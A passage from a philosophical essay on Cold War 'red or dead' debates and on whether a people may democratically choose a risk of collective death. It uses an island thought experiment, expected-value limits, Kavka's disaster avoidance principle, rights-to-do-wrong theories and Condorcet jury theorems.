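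Hans Morgenthau, an international relations theorist who had supported American nuclear armament in the 1950s, raised a deeper problem in a 1961 essay. Bousquet (2024) explains in *Nuclear existentialism* that Morgenthau thought people find meaning in death partly by giving their lives for a cause, or by leaving behind works and people who will remember them. A nuclear war could destroy the cause, the works and anyone who might remember. Hook denied that people who resisted great evils in the past had been certain that anyone would survive, but they did not need certainty. The fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto, for example, could hope that someone, somewhere, would live in freedom after them.

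### Jaspers and the life worth living

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers gave a radio talk on the atomic bomb in 1956 and expanded it into a book in 1958, which appeared in English as *The Future of Mankind* in 1961. Jaspers thought that humanity would probably destroy itself unless it abolished war, but he gave equal weight to a second danger, the total rule he had seen under the Nazis and saw again in the Soviet Union. Time's *Books* (1961) quotes him as saying that the bomb threatens life, while total rule threatens "a life that is worth living".

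Jaspers therefore refused to accept totalitarian rule in exchange for getting rid of the bomb. In his view, people are free by nature and most truly human when they are willing to sacrifice their lives for something more than survival. Under total rule, he thought, people would not even have the life that animals have in nature. Bousquet quotes his conclusion that people may stake "individual life as well as all life" for the sake of a life worth living.

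The phrase passes from one person's life to everyone's without saying who may stake the lives of people who have not agreed. A soldier who volunteers for a dangerous mission stakes his own life. If a government risks the death of all humanity, it also stakes the lives of infants, and of adults who would rather live under a tyrant. Jaspers's account of sacrifice explains why the soldier's choice can be admirable, but it does not give the government a power to authorise the risk on everyone else's behalf. (Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of the same era, held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence.)

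Jaspers did not recommend war, and he rejected despair about either danger. He thought that dropping one atomic bomb would not necessarily lead to the use of every other bomb or the death of every human being, and that if fear of the bomb drove humanity into slavery, people might eventually recover their freedom. He hoped that individuals would change morally and then create a new kind of politics. Andrén (2019), in *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility*, notes that Jaspers gave this responsibility to every individual because he did not trust politicians to prevent another world war.

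But if slavery may end, Jaspers has less reason to treat the two dangers as equal. People might also recover from a war, unless it left no survivors. Jaspers could respond that modern technology might make total rule permanent.

### How much risk is worth taking?

The writer in *The Cold War and the West* who criticised heroic language also thought the claim that "nothing would justify a nuclear war" had little practical meaning beyond ruling out a first strike. The real problem was how to balance the risk of nuclear war against the risk of communist expansion. Arithmetic can clarify this problem, but it cannot supply the values used in the calculation.

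The previous section gave death a value of zero. More generally, let *F* be the value of freedom, *S* the value of subjection and *D* the value of death, with *F* the highest and *D* the lowest. If resistance carries a risk of death *p* and otherwise succeeds, it has the higher expected value when

(1 − *p*) × *F* + *p* × *D* > *S*.

Rearranging this gives the largest risk worth taking:

*p* < (*F* − *S*) / (*F* − *D*).

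The top of the fraction is what people lose through subjection, and the bottom is what they lose through death. With *F* at 100 and *D* at 0, the limit is 60 percent if *S* is 40 and 20 percent if *S* is 80. The islanders' 30 percent risk is therefore worth taking on the first valuation but not on the second. They could agree on every fact about the garrison and its weapons and still disagree about whether to resist. (Nick Bostrom has made a similar calculation about AI.)

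If subjection is as bad as death, the limit rises to 100 percent. The Warsaw Ghetto fighters were in roughly that position, since the Nazis meant to kill them whether or not they resisted. We can therefore learn little from Hook's comparison about people who could expect to live for decades under foreign rule.

So far *D* has counted only the deaths of people now alive. McMahan argues that human extinction would also be terrible because of what it would prevent. Human culture would stop developing, and an enormous number of people who might have had good lives would never exist. If *D* includes this loss, it falls below zero and the limit falls with it:

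| Value of death (*D*) | Largest risk if *S* = 40 | Largest risk if *S* = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% |
| −100 | 30% | 10% |
| −900 | 6% | 2% |
| −9,900 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

If extinction is infinitely bad, no risk of it is worth taking, however good freedom is. Hook noticed that some of his opponents were committed to something like this. They argued that the West was not free enough to justify a war in its defence, but also thought such a war would probably destroy mankind. On that view, he said, even a perfectly free West would not be worth a war, so their complaints about its faults were irrelevant.

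The table assumes that later generations would do about as well whether their ancestors resisted or submitted. Suppose instead that there are ten generations, each with a life worth 100 in freedom or 40 in subjection, and that extinction counts as zero for all of them. If subjection lasts for all ten generations, freedom is worth 1,000 in total and submission 400. The limit is then (1,000 − 400) / 1,000, or 60 percent, the same as for one generation. But if the foreign rulers leave after the first generation, submission is worth 40 + 900 = 940, and the limit drops to 6 percent.

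How long subjection would last therefore matters a great deal. Russell expected tyranny to change, and McMahan thought that Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever". If they were right, counting later generations greatly strengthens the case for submitting. In the island case, subjection is stipulated to be permanent, so the islanders' descendants would lose their freedom too. Counting them therefore does not lower the limit unless the islanders also value the survival of their culture for its own sake.

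Real governments had to compare two policies, each with some risk of both disasters. Under the same approach, moving from nuclear deterrence to unilateral disarmament is an improvement if

(fall in the risk of war) × (*F* − *D*) > (rise in the risk of subjection) × (*F* − *S*).

If *F* is 100, *S* is 40 and *D* is 0, people should accept up to 1.67 percentage points more risk of subjection to remove one point of risk of war. If *D* is −900, they should accept nearly 17 points. McMahan used a more cautious version of this principle, without numbers. He held that a policy is better if it makes the worse disaster less likely without making the lesser one more likely by a significantly greater amount, as long as its other effects are not too bad.

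He concluded that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons and rely on strong conventional forces than to continue its existing policy. He allowed that a small arsenal meant only to deter nuclear attack might be better than either.

### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka thought that nobody had the numbers needed to calculate expected value. In a 1980 paper he described the choice as one between a smaller risk of nuclear war, the graver disaster, and a greater risk of domination by the rival superpower. People might be able to rank the disasters and their probabilities but not measure them, in which case they could not apply the rule of maximising expected value. Another well-known rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but it takes no account of how unlikely that outcome is.

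Kavka proposed a different rule for such cases, the disaster avoidance principle. Under this rule, when people must choose between potential disasters knowing only these rankings, it is rational to pick the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". Kavka thought deterrence was less likely to lead to war than disarmament was to lead to Soviet domination, so he concluded that deterrence offered the better chance of avoiding both. He also concluded that it was permissible from a utilitarian point of view, which judges policies by their consequences for everyone.

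McMahan objects that Kavka needs a further comparison, because disarmament could still lead to war and deterrence could still lead to Soviet domination. Suppose that deterrence carries a 10 percent risk of war and disarmament a 15 percent risk of domination, as Kavka's ranking requires, and that disarmament also carries a 1 percent risk of war. If deterrence carries a 3 percent risk of domination, its total risk of disaster is 13 percent, against 16 percent for disarmament. If deterrence instead carries an 8 percent risk of domination, its total is 18 percent and disarmament is safer. Kavka's ranking is the same in both cases. People who cannot measure the risks may not know which case they are in, and so may not know what the principle recommends.

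Another problem is that the principle gives no weight to how much worse one disaster is than the other. The formula for comparing policies adds the two risks together, which treats subjection and death as equally bad. A person who followed the principle would choose a 1 percent risk of human extinction over a 2 percent risk of foreign rule. Defenders of the principle could limit it to disasters of roughly equal size, but then Russell and McMahan would say that it doesn't apply to nuclear war.

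The results can be extreme in the island case. Suppose the islanders know only that they might survive if they resist, not how great the risk is. Submission is certain to bring one of the two disasters, so resistance is always less likely to end in disaster, even if the true risk of death is 99 percent. Kavka conceded that when the graver disaster is very likely, avoiding disaster altogether becomes "a rather forlorn hope", and people should care more about limiting the damage. But people need at least a rough idea of the probability to use this exception. Kavka thought the probability of nuclear war under deterrence was low, while McMahan thought it was significant.

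McMahan concedes that if disarmament made Soviet domination almost certain, it might be rational to prefer deterrence, even if disarmament reduced the risk of war by about as much as it increased the risk of domination. The islanders are in much the same position, because they must choose between certain subjection and a gamble.

### Who was entitled to choose

The debate did show that the slogans were misleading. Howe (1962), a literary critic who also wrote for the *Partisan Review* symposium, dismissed both and thought it pointless to choose between war and surrender while other courses remained open. Yet each of those courses still carried some risk of both disasters, and most participants wrote as if "we" could accept that risk together.

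Hook said that the Cold War was about "the freedom of people to choose their own way of life". He did not explain how people in countries such as India or Brazil could exercise that freedom if an American decision led to a war that killed them. Jaspers made every individual responsible for humanity's future, but he expected a moral change to spread from a few people to the many and did not describe how the many could decide.

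A few writers came closer to asking who had the right to choose. McMahan distinguished a personal preference for death over Soviet rule from a judgement about what would be better for one's whole country, and argued that even the second was too narrow, because people in the Soviet Union and neutral countries would die in the war too, and later generations might never exist. The editorial in the *Canadian Journal of Theology* likewise asked how anyone could prove his own nobility by bringing horrors on friends, enemies, bystanders and people not yet born.

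According to the same editorial, Lester Pearson, who became prime minister of Canada in 1963, had said that communist domination might conceivably be a lesser evil than total destruction. His opponents used the remark in an election campaign as evidence that he was "soft on Communism", and after that almost every Canadian politician avoided the issue. Voters therefore chose leaders without hearing them discuss the decision they might have to make between war and surrender.

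McMahan says that politicians in the United States sometimes deliberately frightened the public to win support for new weapons. The *Partisan Review* contributor who objected to heroic language thought leaders could not avoid feeding popular belligerence, because they had to convince the enemy that the country would resist. If so, deterrence itself made it harder for the public to consider calmly whether to continue it. Support for deterrence in such conditions is poor evidence that people knowingly accepted the risk.

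Some defenders of deterrence argued that people who would each risk death for their country should be willing to risk nuclear destruction together. McMahan answers that each of them may be willing to die only on the assumption that others will live. A soldier who would give his life for his children has not agreed to a plan that might kill them too. The 751 adult islanders do not make this assumption, because they know that either everyone will live or everyone will die. They have all voted to resist, but their vote puts the 249 children at risk as well.

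## Does a people have a right to make a disastrous choice?

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau remarks that a people can always change its laws, even good ones. If it chooses to harm itself, he asks, "who can have a right to stop it?" Taken at face value, this implies that the third country should not send its navy. The islanders voted to risk their own island, so nobody may disarm them, even to save their lives.

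### What Rousseau's remark covers

Rousseau makes the remark while classifying laws, and the harm he has in mind is a people's repeal of a good constitution. But he denies that declaring war and making peace are acts of the sovereign people, because they apply the law to a particular case. He says the Athenian assembly was likewise acting as an official, not as a lawmaker, when it honoured one man and punished another. The islanders' vote also looks like a decision about a particular case, since it concerns one outside power and one offer.

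Rousseau also doubts that a people ever harms itself on purpose. He thinks the general will, the will that citizens share for their common good, is always right, but their deliberations can go wrong. The people is "never corrupted, but it is often deceived". In his view, a people that chooses disaster is therefore mistaken about its own good, but nobody may overrule it.

Two of his other claims go further and imply that the choice is innocent. He says that the body of the people cannot wish to hurt all its members, and that a law cannot be unjust, since "no one is unjust to himself". The first claim doesn't excuse the islanders, because they can accept a risk that everyone will die without wishing to hurt anyone. The second holds only for members of the collective body, which Rousseau describes as having as many members as the assembly has votes. On the island, that means 751. The 249 children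 must live or die by the decision but don't belong to the body that makes it, so that body can be unjust to them.

Rousseau would have told the islanders to refuse the offer, because he thinks a people that promises simply to obey a master ceases to be a people. But resistance also fits awkwardly with his theory. He says the social contract must protect each member's person and goods while leaving him to obey only himself. Accepting the offer would keep the islanders and their goods safe but end their self-rule, while resisting would mean risking their lives to keep it.

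Rousseau allows the state to ask a citizen to die for it, because the social contract exists to preserve those who made it, and anyone who lives safely because others take risks should take risks in turn. This explains why a soldier might have to die so that his neighbours can live, but not why all the parties to the contract should risk dying together. Rousseau compares the citizen's risk to that of a man who jumps from a window to escape a fire. The comparison does not fit the islanders, since nobody would die under foreign rule.

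### From a person's right to a people's right

The modern version of Rousseau's idea begins with individuals. In a 1981 article, Jeremy Waldron imagined someone who wins a lottery fairly, spends the money on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. The winner acts wrongly, but nobody may take the money from him. Waldron argued that there must be rights to do wrong because rights are general. A right protects a person's choices across an area of life, such as how she uses her money or her vote. If it covered only choices that morality neither required nor forbade, it would protect little except trivial decisions.

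*Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) rejects that last step. Some permissible acts are morally better than others, so people can make serious moral choices without a right to do wrong. The lottery winner might be obliged to give away a tenth of his money but free to decide whether to give away half. People can also shape their lives by choosing between morally equal but very different options, such as careers. The paper attributes the feeling that we must leave some wrongdoers alone to caution, since interfering wrongly is usually riskier than holding back.

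The islanders cannot rely on the navy's restraint if caution is its only reason for holding back. We can often hold back from a wrongdoer because someone can stop him or hold him to account later. But if the navy holds back here, 1,000 people may die, and nothing done later could reverse that. A wrongful intervention would also be hard to undo, since the islanders would spend the rest of their lives under foreign rule.

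Walzer (1981) extends the right to whole peoples, holding in *Philosophy and Democracy* that in a democracy "the people have a right to act wrongly". In his view, the people are bound by the laws, so they are entitled to rule whether or not they know best. He imagines two buttons on his desk, one that puts policy A into effect and one that puts policy B into effect. He is convinced that A is right, but the people choose B. As a citizen, he must wait for their decision and then accept that B should go ahead, though he may keep arguing for A.

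Walzer limits this right. A people may redistribute its own income but not a neighbouring country's. Its decisions must be general and may not single out particular people for special treatment. It also may not give up its right to make future decisions or shut any group of its members out of them.

That last limit counts against both of the island's options. Acceptance would certainly end the islanders' self-government, so on Walzer's view they have no right to accept. Resistance has a 30 percent chance of ending it and of depriving 249 future voters of any part in it. Walzer was thinking of a people that votes to end its elections, and it is unclear how he would treat one that risks its voters' lives.

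Unlike the person with the two buttons, a foreign admiral is not a citizen and has no duty to obey the islanders' laws, so he needs some other reason to defer to their vote. The political theorist Anna Stilz offers one in *Reply to My Critics* (2021). She argues that a state can have a right against outside interference even when its decisions fall short of social justice. Outsiders owe respect to a legitimate procedure of collective self-determination because the state's members have an important interest in it. Not every state qualifies. In *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, an interview with Morales-Gálvez, Stilz discussed three conditions of legitimacy: the state must rightfully occupy its territory, meet standards of basic justice and be self-determining.

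To explain why self-determination matters, Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, compares three theories of why colonial powers had to leave:

- They governed their colonies unjustly.
- They gave colonial subjects no democratic representation.
- They imposed institutions that their subjects could not affirm as their own.

Stilz favours the third theory, and the island example shows its appeal. The outside power promises to govern kindly, so the islanders would have little to complain about under the first theory. It could also satisfy the second by giving each of them an equal vote in its own, much larger parliament. The islanders might still reject its rule, and the third theory explains their objection. It also explains how a navy could wrong them by disarming them, even with the best intentions.

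Stilz's argument protects the islanders only if their choice is compatible with basic justice. A state with an unfair tax system falls short of social justice but can keep its claim against outsiders, while a state that massacres its citizens violates basic justice and loses that claim. Exposing 249 children to a 30 percent chance of death looks much more serious than an unfair tax. But every country that resists an invasion puts its children in some danger, and few people think Poland lost its claims against outsiders by fighting in 1939. Somewhere between an ordinary war and certain death for everyone, the danger becomes too great for a state to keep its claim, but Stilz's three conditions do not specify that point.

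### Øverland and Barry's objection

Øverland and Barry (2011), in *Do Democratic Societies Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, reject the democratic version of the right altogether. The thesis they attack has several parts:

1. Some class of policies and institutions is really wrong, not just unpopular with outsiders.
2. A democratic society adopts one of them through its democratic procedures.
3. Other agents then have a duty not to intervene actively to prevent it.

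They add that defenders of the thesis usually limit the first part. A majority may have no right to enslave a minority, to disenfranchise it arbitrarily or to start a wrongful war. But many defenders still think it would be wrong in principle to prevent certain other wrongs.

Øverland and Barry make their claim only in principle, so someone who accepts it can still oppose most interventions because they kill people, often fail and give powerful states an excuse to bully weak ones. Those reasons are much weaker in the island case, where the navy could disarm everyone overnight without bloodshed. If resistance is wrong and there is no democratic right to do wrong, the islanders can object to the navy's motives or reliability, but not to its overriding their vote.

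The usual exceptions also challenge the thesis. Slavery, disenfranchisement and aggressive war all seriously violate someone's rights, and voting for them doesn't oblige outsiders to allow them. Defenders of the thesis can plausibly keep the right for lesser wrongs, such as a badly designed pension law. To apply it to the island, they would have to explain why risking children's lives is not another exception.

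### Wellman's objection

The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman criticised Stilz's position in a 2021 symposium on her book *Territorial Sovereignty*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a claim against interference when she behaves badly without violating anyone's rights.
2. She has no such claim when her act would violate someone else's rights.
3. A state that commits an injustice violates people's rights, so the individual's right to do wrong gives it no cover.
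4. States might have some special feature that protects them where individuals have no protection, but the value of collective self-determination is not enough.
5. Even if it were enough, it would protect only injustices against the state's own citizens and never violations of outsiders' rights.

Waldron's lottery winner fits the first premise, because the charity has no right to his money. The second premise is too strong for minor wrongs. If you promise to attend your brother's wedding and then stay at home, you violate one of his rights, but nobody may force you to go. The premise is much harder to deny when the wrong is grave. A mother has no claim to be left alone while she exposes her child to a 30 percent chance of death, even if she does it to spare them both a life she finds humiliating.

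Wellman and Stilz disagree most directly about the fourth premise. In defending self-determination, Wellman and Andrew Altman have argued that the inherent value of democratic rule rests on "an irreducibly collective moral right". Wellman can therefore hold that outsiders must respect a people's just decisions while denying that this value protects unjust ones. Stilz can reply that outsiders do not really respect a procedure if they step in whenever they think it has produced the wrong answer. That reply is good for decisions that a people can correct later, but weaker for decisions that might leave nobody to correct them.

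In the fifth premise, Wellman means that if his earlier arguments failed, self-determination could at most justify a state in wronging its own citizens, because foreigners' lives are not a people's own affairs. He does not grant that a state may do so.

This last point doesn't affect the islanders in the original case, because they endanger only themselves. But if twelve foreign nurses worked in the clinics and could not leave, the third country could intervene for the nurses' sake, and the islanders could not object that they were governing themselves. The point matters far more if a choice might kill everyone on Earth, because most of the people at risk would be outsiders, whichever people made the choice.

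The children are members of the island's people, so Wellman's distinction leaves them unprotected. It would be strange if the navy could act to save a foreign nurse's baby but not an islander's baby in the next cot. A child who dies will never share in the self-government that the risk is meant to save, so it doesn't help a defender of the islanders to say that members will one day share in it.

### One will and one life?

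Rousseau, Walzer and Stilz need not all treat a people as a person, but the claim that a people may harm itself is appealing because of that comparison. *The Case for Self-Determination* (Binder 1992) traces the comparison to the Romantic era, when writers thought that a person creates herself much as an artist creates a work, and that a nation creates itself through revolution. According to Binder, thinkers as different as Marx, Mill and the Italian nationalist Giuseppe Mazzini agreed that the peoples of central Europe would become fit for self-rule only by winning their freedom themselves. That view gives foreigners a reason not to win it for them, but it doesn't settle whether some members of a people may risk the lives of others.

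A people's will also differs from a person's because it can be inconsistent even when no member contradicts herself. Suppose the islanders were less united and thought resistance justified only if foreign rule would be intolerable and resistance had a good enough chance. Of the 751 adults, 250 believe both things, 250 believe only that foreign rule would be intolerable, and 251 believe only that the chance is good enough. Then 500 accept the first claim and 501 accept the second, but only 250 favour resistance. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion. One person who reasoned this way would be confused, and her friends would tell her to reconsider. Philip Pettit calls this kind of majority result a discursive dilemma.

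The unanimous vote avoids this problem, but somebody must still decide who belongs to the people before they can vote, a question that doesn't arise when a person chooses for herself. When President Woodrow Wilson championed self-determination after the First World War, his own secretary of state, Robert Lansing, wondered what unit he had in mind. The political theorist David Miller similarly argues that theories of self-determination inspired by Kant, including those of Waldron and Stilz, tacitly rely on the political identities they are meant to do without. This difficulty is easy to miss on the island because the sea provides the boundary. On a continent, moving the border a few miles might turn a majority for resistance into a minority.

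The comparison is weakest on matters of life and death. Someone who harms herself suffers the harm, but a people can be harmed only through its members, who don't all stand to lose the same amount. An 85-year-old islander who expects to live five more years would lose an average of one and a half of them to resistance, while a five-year-old who expects to live another 80 would lose 24. The child would also live longest with the outcome, whether freedom or foreign rule, but nobody has asked her whether the risk is worth taking.

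A people also has no single life to risk, because it can gradually disappear even if each of its members lives out her own life. So the second step of the main argument, that a people has the same relation to its members as a person has to herself, fails in the case where the islanders need it.

### Authors, or people with a say?

The islanders could drop the idea of a collective person and appeal to what each voter does. If the voters brought about the decision, perhaps it belongs to them the way a private decision belongs to the person who makes it.

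Niko Kolodny, Thomas Christiano and Jason Brennan are among the philosophers who doubt that voting makes each person the author of the result. On their view, voting gives a person a say, but she controls only her own decision. If one islander had voted the other way, the result would have been 750 to 1 and, under majority rule, the island would still have resisted. Kolodny and another sceptic, Daniel Viehoff, think democracy is valuable in itself only because it makes people equals.

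Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, reply that several people can be the authors of something that none of them controls. They give the example of a couple painting their house blue, and say that people share an intention when three things are true:

1. Each of them aims at their doing it together.
2. Each has a plan to contribute, and the plans are compatible.
3. Most are disposed to do their part if they think enough of the others will do theirs.

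When such an intention brings about its result in the normal way, those who share it are joint authors. The four members of a jazz quartet make the music together, though none of them controls how the piece sounds. Lovett and Zuehl reject the idea of a collective mind, and their account does not need one. They argue that if "The People" had a will distinct from every citizen's, it would be a mystery why satisfying it made any citizen more autonomous.

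Lovett and Zuehl test their view with an imaginary algorithm, built by a reliable deity, that produces perfectly just laws. Replacing parliament with it would make everyone equally powerless, so equality cannot explain what would be lost. They think the citizens would lose their joint authorship of the laws, even if the better laws made the change worthwhile. The islanders could claim the same loss under a governor who never made a mistake.

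Another of Lovett and Zuehl's cases supports the islanders more strongly. A country elects a right-wing party, but a foreign power would have staged a coup if the Communists had won. The voters get the government they chose, yet Lovett and Zuehl think the voters' authorship is impaired because they could not have put anyone else in power. Suppose the third country will disarm the islanders only if they vote to resist. Even a vote to accept foreign rule would then be less their own. The threat damages their self-government before any sailor lands, which is a good reason to think they have a claim against the threat itself.

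But joint authorship may be worth less when the choice is desperate. Lovett and Zuehl say that a person who must become an engineer or be shot in the head is hardly the author of her career. Her authorship depends on whether she sees her options as acceptable. An islander who would be proud to resist may therefore have more authorship than one who finds both options horrifying. Either way, the outside power that set the terms has made the choice less the islanders' own.

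Lovett and Zuehl are also open to the idea that a morally bad life is worse for being self-authored. If so, self-government is valuable only when people use it well enough, and a disastrous vote might lack that value. But they think we can owe people the conditions for self-government even when their aims are inauthentic, as we may owe grown children the chance to make their own decisions. The islanders could try to extend this reasoning from inauthentic choices to wrong ones.

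Some decisions should not be joint. Lovett and Zuehl agree that letting your fellow citizens vote on whom you marry would damage your autonomy, because you would often lose and could easily have lost even when you won. The choice to risk your life seems at least as personal. The islanders could reply that each of them can marry separately, but they must resist or submit together. This explains why they need a collective decision, but not why it may apply to people who took no part in it.

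By the three conditions above, neither the children nor the adults who lose such a vote are its joint authors (a later section considers the adults). Being an author also doesn't entitle anyone to impose the result on others. If the jazz quartet plays until four in the morning, playing together makes all four players joint authors of the noise and jointly responsible for it, but the neighbours they keep awake haven't agreed to it.

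### Caplan's parallel

The economist Bryan Caplan instead objects that people who defend a democracy's right to be wrong are inconsistent. In a 2008 article, he pointed out that they rarely object when governments overrule individuals for their own good. Most accept drug laws and compulsory pension schemes. If it is right to stop one man from hurting himself, Caplan asks, how could it be wrong to stop a group, whose mistakes hurt more people?

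Brennan and Christopher Freiman add a variation on Mill's damaged bridge. A hundred marathon runners are about to cross a bridge that can hold only ten, and nobody can warn them. No single runner makes a significant difference to whether the bridge collapses, but it still seems right to fence it off. Brennan and Freiman conclude that paternalists cannot excuse bad voting by saying that a single vote hardly matters.

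Caplan shows that many people hold views that are hard to reconcile, but not which of them they should give up. Someone could accept his parallel and oppose paternalism towards individuals as well as democracies. Others can try to explain why they treat the two cases differently:

- The driver who must wear a seat belt can vote against the government that requires it. The islanders have no vote in the third country, and its paternalism would also be a form of domination. This is a reason to reject foreign interference, but it doesn't answer Caplan if the islanders' own constitutional court wants to stop them.
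- People who accept seat belt laws seldom think doctors should force chemotherapy on a competent adult. They tolerate paternalism in small matters and reject it in decisions that shape a whole life. Independence from a foreign master seems to belong with the chemotherapy.
- The runners do not know that the bridge will collapse, but the islanders know the risk they are taking. A soft paternalist would stop the runners and let the islanders go ahead. (How far better information would improve real voters' decisions is a separate question.)

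These replies would be fairly convincing if a democracy's mistakes harmed only the people who made them, but they also harm children. If every third runner carried a small child, which is roughly the island's ratio of children to adults, even someone who thinks informed adults may cross any bridge they like would want to get the children off it. Doing so would not be paternalism towards the adults. It can therefore be easier to justify stopping a democracy than stopping a person, and a right that protects a lone smoker's choice may not protect the voters' choice.

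### What kind of right the islanders have

The islanders' best case is for a claim against interference. They have an interest in governing themselves under institutions they can affirm, and a threat to overrule them damages that interest even if it is never carried out. The claim is strongest against a country that wants to disarm them to keep its shipping lanes undisturbed, or because it thinks it knows better than 751 informed adults how they should live. It is much weaker against a country that acts to save the children. If the navy could take the 249 children to safety, it would have far less reason to disarm the adults.

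This claim does not make the choice permissible. Waldron, Walzer and Stilz all ask what others must do when a choice is wrong, so their arguments cannot show that the choice is right. Rousseau argues more directly that nobody is unjust to himself, but he leaves the children out of "himself". Whether the islanders may resist still depends on how bad subjection would be, how great the danger is and what they owe the people who would die with them.

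The vote also gives them no new power to authorise the risk. The 751 adults' personal agreements would have the same moral effect even if the islanders had never thought of themselves as a people. The vote lets them act together, but it cannot replace the consent of the 249 who have not agreed.

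## What an idealised democracy would fix, and what it would not

Many objections to letting a people gamble with its own life are really objections to how people vote. The islanders escape these objections by stipulation, because their vote is ideal in five ways:

- The voters are well informed. Real voters often know little about politics because learning about it takes effort and one vote almost never changes the result, as Porter and Gibbons (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*.
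- They are equal. In reality one person may control a decision about mass death. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, quote Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up a telephone and "in twenty-five minutes seventy million people will be dead".
- Nobody manipulates them. Špecián, in *Democracy and Anthropic Risk*, warns that online campaigners can aim their messages precisely and quickly learn which ones work, so they can exploit people's predictable mistakes.
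- They deliberate and then vote on the question in front of them. Real voters, Špecián notes, may use a vote that will probably decide nothing to show which side they belong to.
- They have time to reconsider. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States took just 45 days to adopt the Patriot Act, which let officials detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them.

But ideal voters can still be wrong. Well-informed people have the available evidence, and that evidence may be misleading.

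### How a majority can know more than its members

Suppose the islanders don't know how dangerous resistance is, and the answer depends on whether the enemy's new missile works. The best-known reason to trust a majority on such a question is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that one of two answers is correct, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If these assumptions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100 percent as the number of voters grows.

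If three voters are each independently right 55 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55³, or 16.6 percent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8 percent. The majority is therefore right 57.5 percent of the time, a little more often than any one voter, because two correct voters can outvote a mistaken one.

With 751 voters, a majority needs 376 correct votes. If each voter is right with probability *p*, we add up

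C(751, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(751 − *k*)

for every *k* from 376 to 751, where C(751, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 751. This gives the following results:

| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 751 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 42.5% | 0.3% |
| 51% | 51.5% | 71% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | almost 100% |

A large electorate magnifies a small tendency to be wrong just as much as a small tendency to be right. Small differences in the islanders' accuracy also determine whether they should defer to experts. If three independent experts are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority is right 97.2 percent of the time. The islanders' majority is right more often than that if each islander is right 55 percent of the time, but much less often if each is right 51 percent of the time.

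### Why shared mistakes spoil the result

A secret ballot stops the islanders from copying one another's votes, but it does not make their votes independent, because they may all have read the same intelligence report.

Suppose the report is sound three times out of four, and each islander has a 60 percent chance of judging the missile correctly when it is sound and a 40 percent chance when it is misleading. Each islander is still right 55 percent of the time, since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. But the majority is now right only about 75 percent of the time, because it is almost always right when the report is sound and almost always wrong when the report is misleading. Adding more voters would not change that.

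Here the majority still does better than one voter. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a revised theorem along these lines, in which large groups can be wrong but do better than small ones. Whether larger groups do better depends, however, on how often and how badly the evidence misleads people. If the report misled readers half the time, and each was right 75 percent of the time with a sound report and 35 percent with a misleading one, the average voter would again be right 55 percent of the time, but the majority would be right only half the time.

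Deliberation gives each islander more information, but it also leads them to rely on the same sources, so they may make the same mistakes. Their unanimity is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. If 751 independent voters were each right 99 percent of the time, they would all be right in only about one vote in 1,900. When everyone agrees on a difficult question of fact, a common source is a likely explanation. A unanimous vote can show that every adult has consented to the risk without showing that they have estimated it correctly.

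People can usually learn from experience which sources to trust. If the island's weather forecaster is often wrong, the fishermen stop listening to him. But the islanders have never faced annihilation, so they cannot check how well their advisers predict it.

### Why a vote cannot discover what freedom is worth

The jury theorem applies to the question of whether the missile works, because it either does or doesn't. But the decision to resist also depends on whether life under foreign rule would be worth less than 70, on the earlier scale where freedom is worth 100 and death zero.

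If the number depends on each person's own convictions, the islanders have no common answer to discover. One islander may be right that her life under the garrison would be worth 40 to her, and her neighbour may be right that his would be worth 80. Counting their votes shows how many people hold each view, but not which view is correct.

Some philosophers think that questions of value have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem could then apply to them, provided the answers do not depend on the vote itself. But we would still need reason to think that each islander is more likely than not to find the right answer, and there is no agreed way to test this. The islanders may also have learned from the same songs and schoolbooks to value independence, which would be another shared source of error.

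A yes-or-no ballot doesn't show which of the two questions a voter is answering. One islander may vote to resist because she thinks the missile is a fake, and another because he would fight even if it were real. If the theorem applied and the majority were right 99.7 percent of the time, anyone who lost the vote would also have to conclude that she was almost certainly mistaken. That might be reasonable if she doubted that the missile was real, but not if she simply cared more about living than the majority did.

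### Porter and Gibbons's case against requiring democracy

Joseph Porter and Adam Gibbons question whether justice requires democracy at all when humanity's survival is at stake. They start from the theory of John Rawls, one of the philosophers who signed the brief on assisted suicide. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose in an "original position", where they know general facts about the world but not who they are or which generation they belong to. He thought they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes one vote for each person and equal access to public office. Porter and Gibbons argue that they would have a reason not to:

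1. People in the original position have to choose principles that they would want earlier generations to have followed.
2. Nobody would want earlier generations to have followed principles that made it harder to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total risk of one at about 1 in 6 over the next century.
3. Democracies have trouble with distant, unlikely and complicated dangers. Voters are often ignorant or irrational, and politicians who want to be re-elected favour benefits that voters will see soon.
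4. Other systems that protect basic liberties might have less trouble. One might give better-informed citizens more influence, and another might choose lawmakers by lot. People have tried very few of the possible systems, so nobody knows which would reduce the risk most.
5. So people in the original position have a reason to allow experiments with such systems and not to require democracy.

Porter and Gibbons compare democracy to a colt that hobbles past with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in even worse shape, but a gambler who hasn't seen them has no reason to bet on the colt in every race. Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know that another system would do better. They also do not say that their argument outweighs every other consideration, including Rawls's view that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect.

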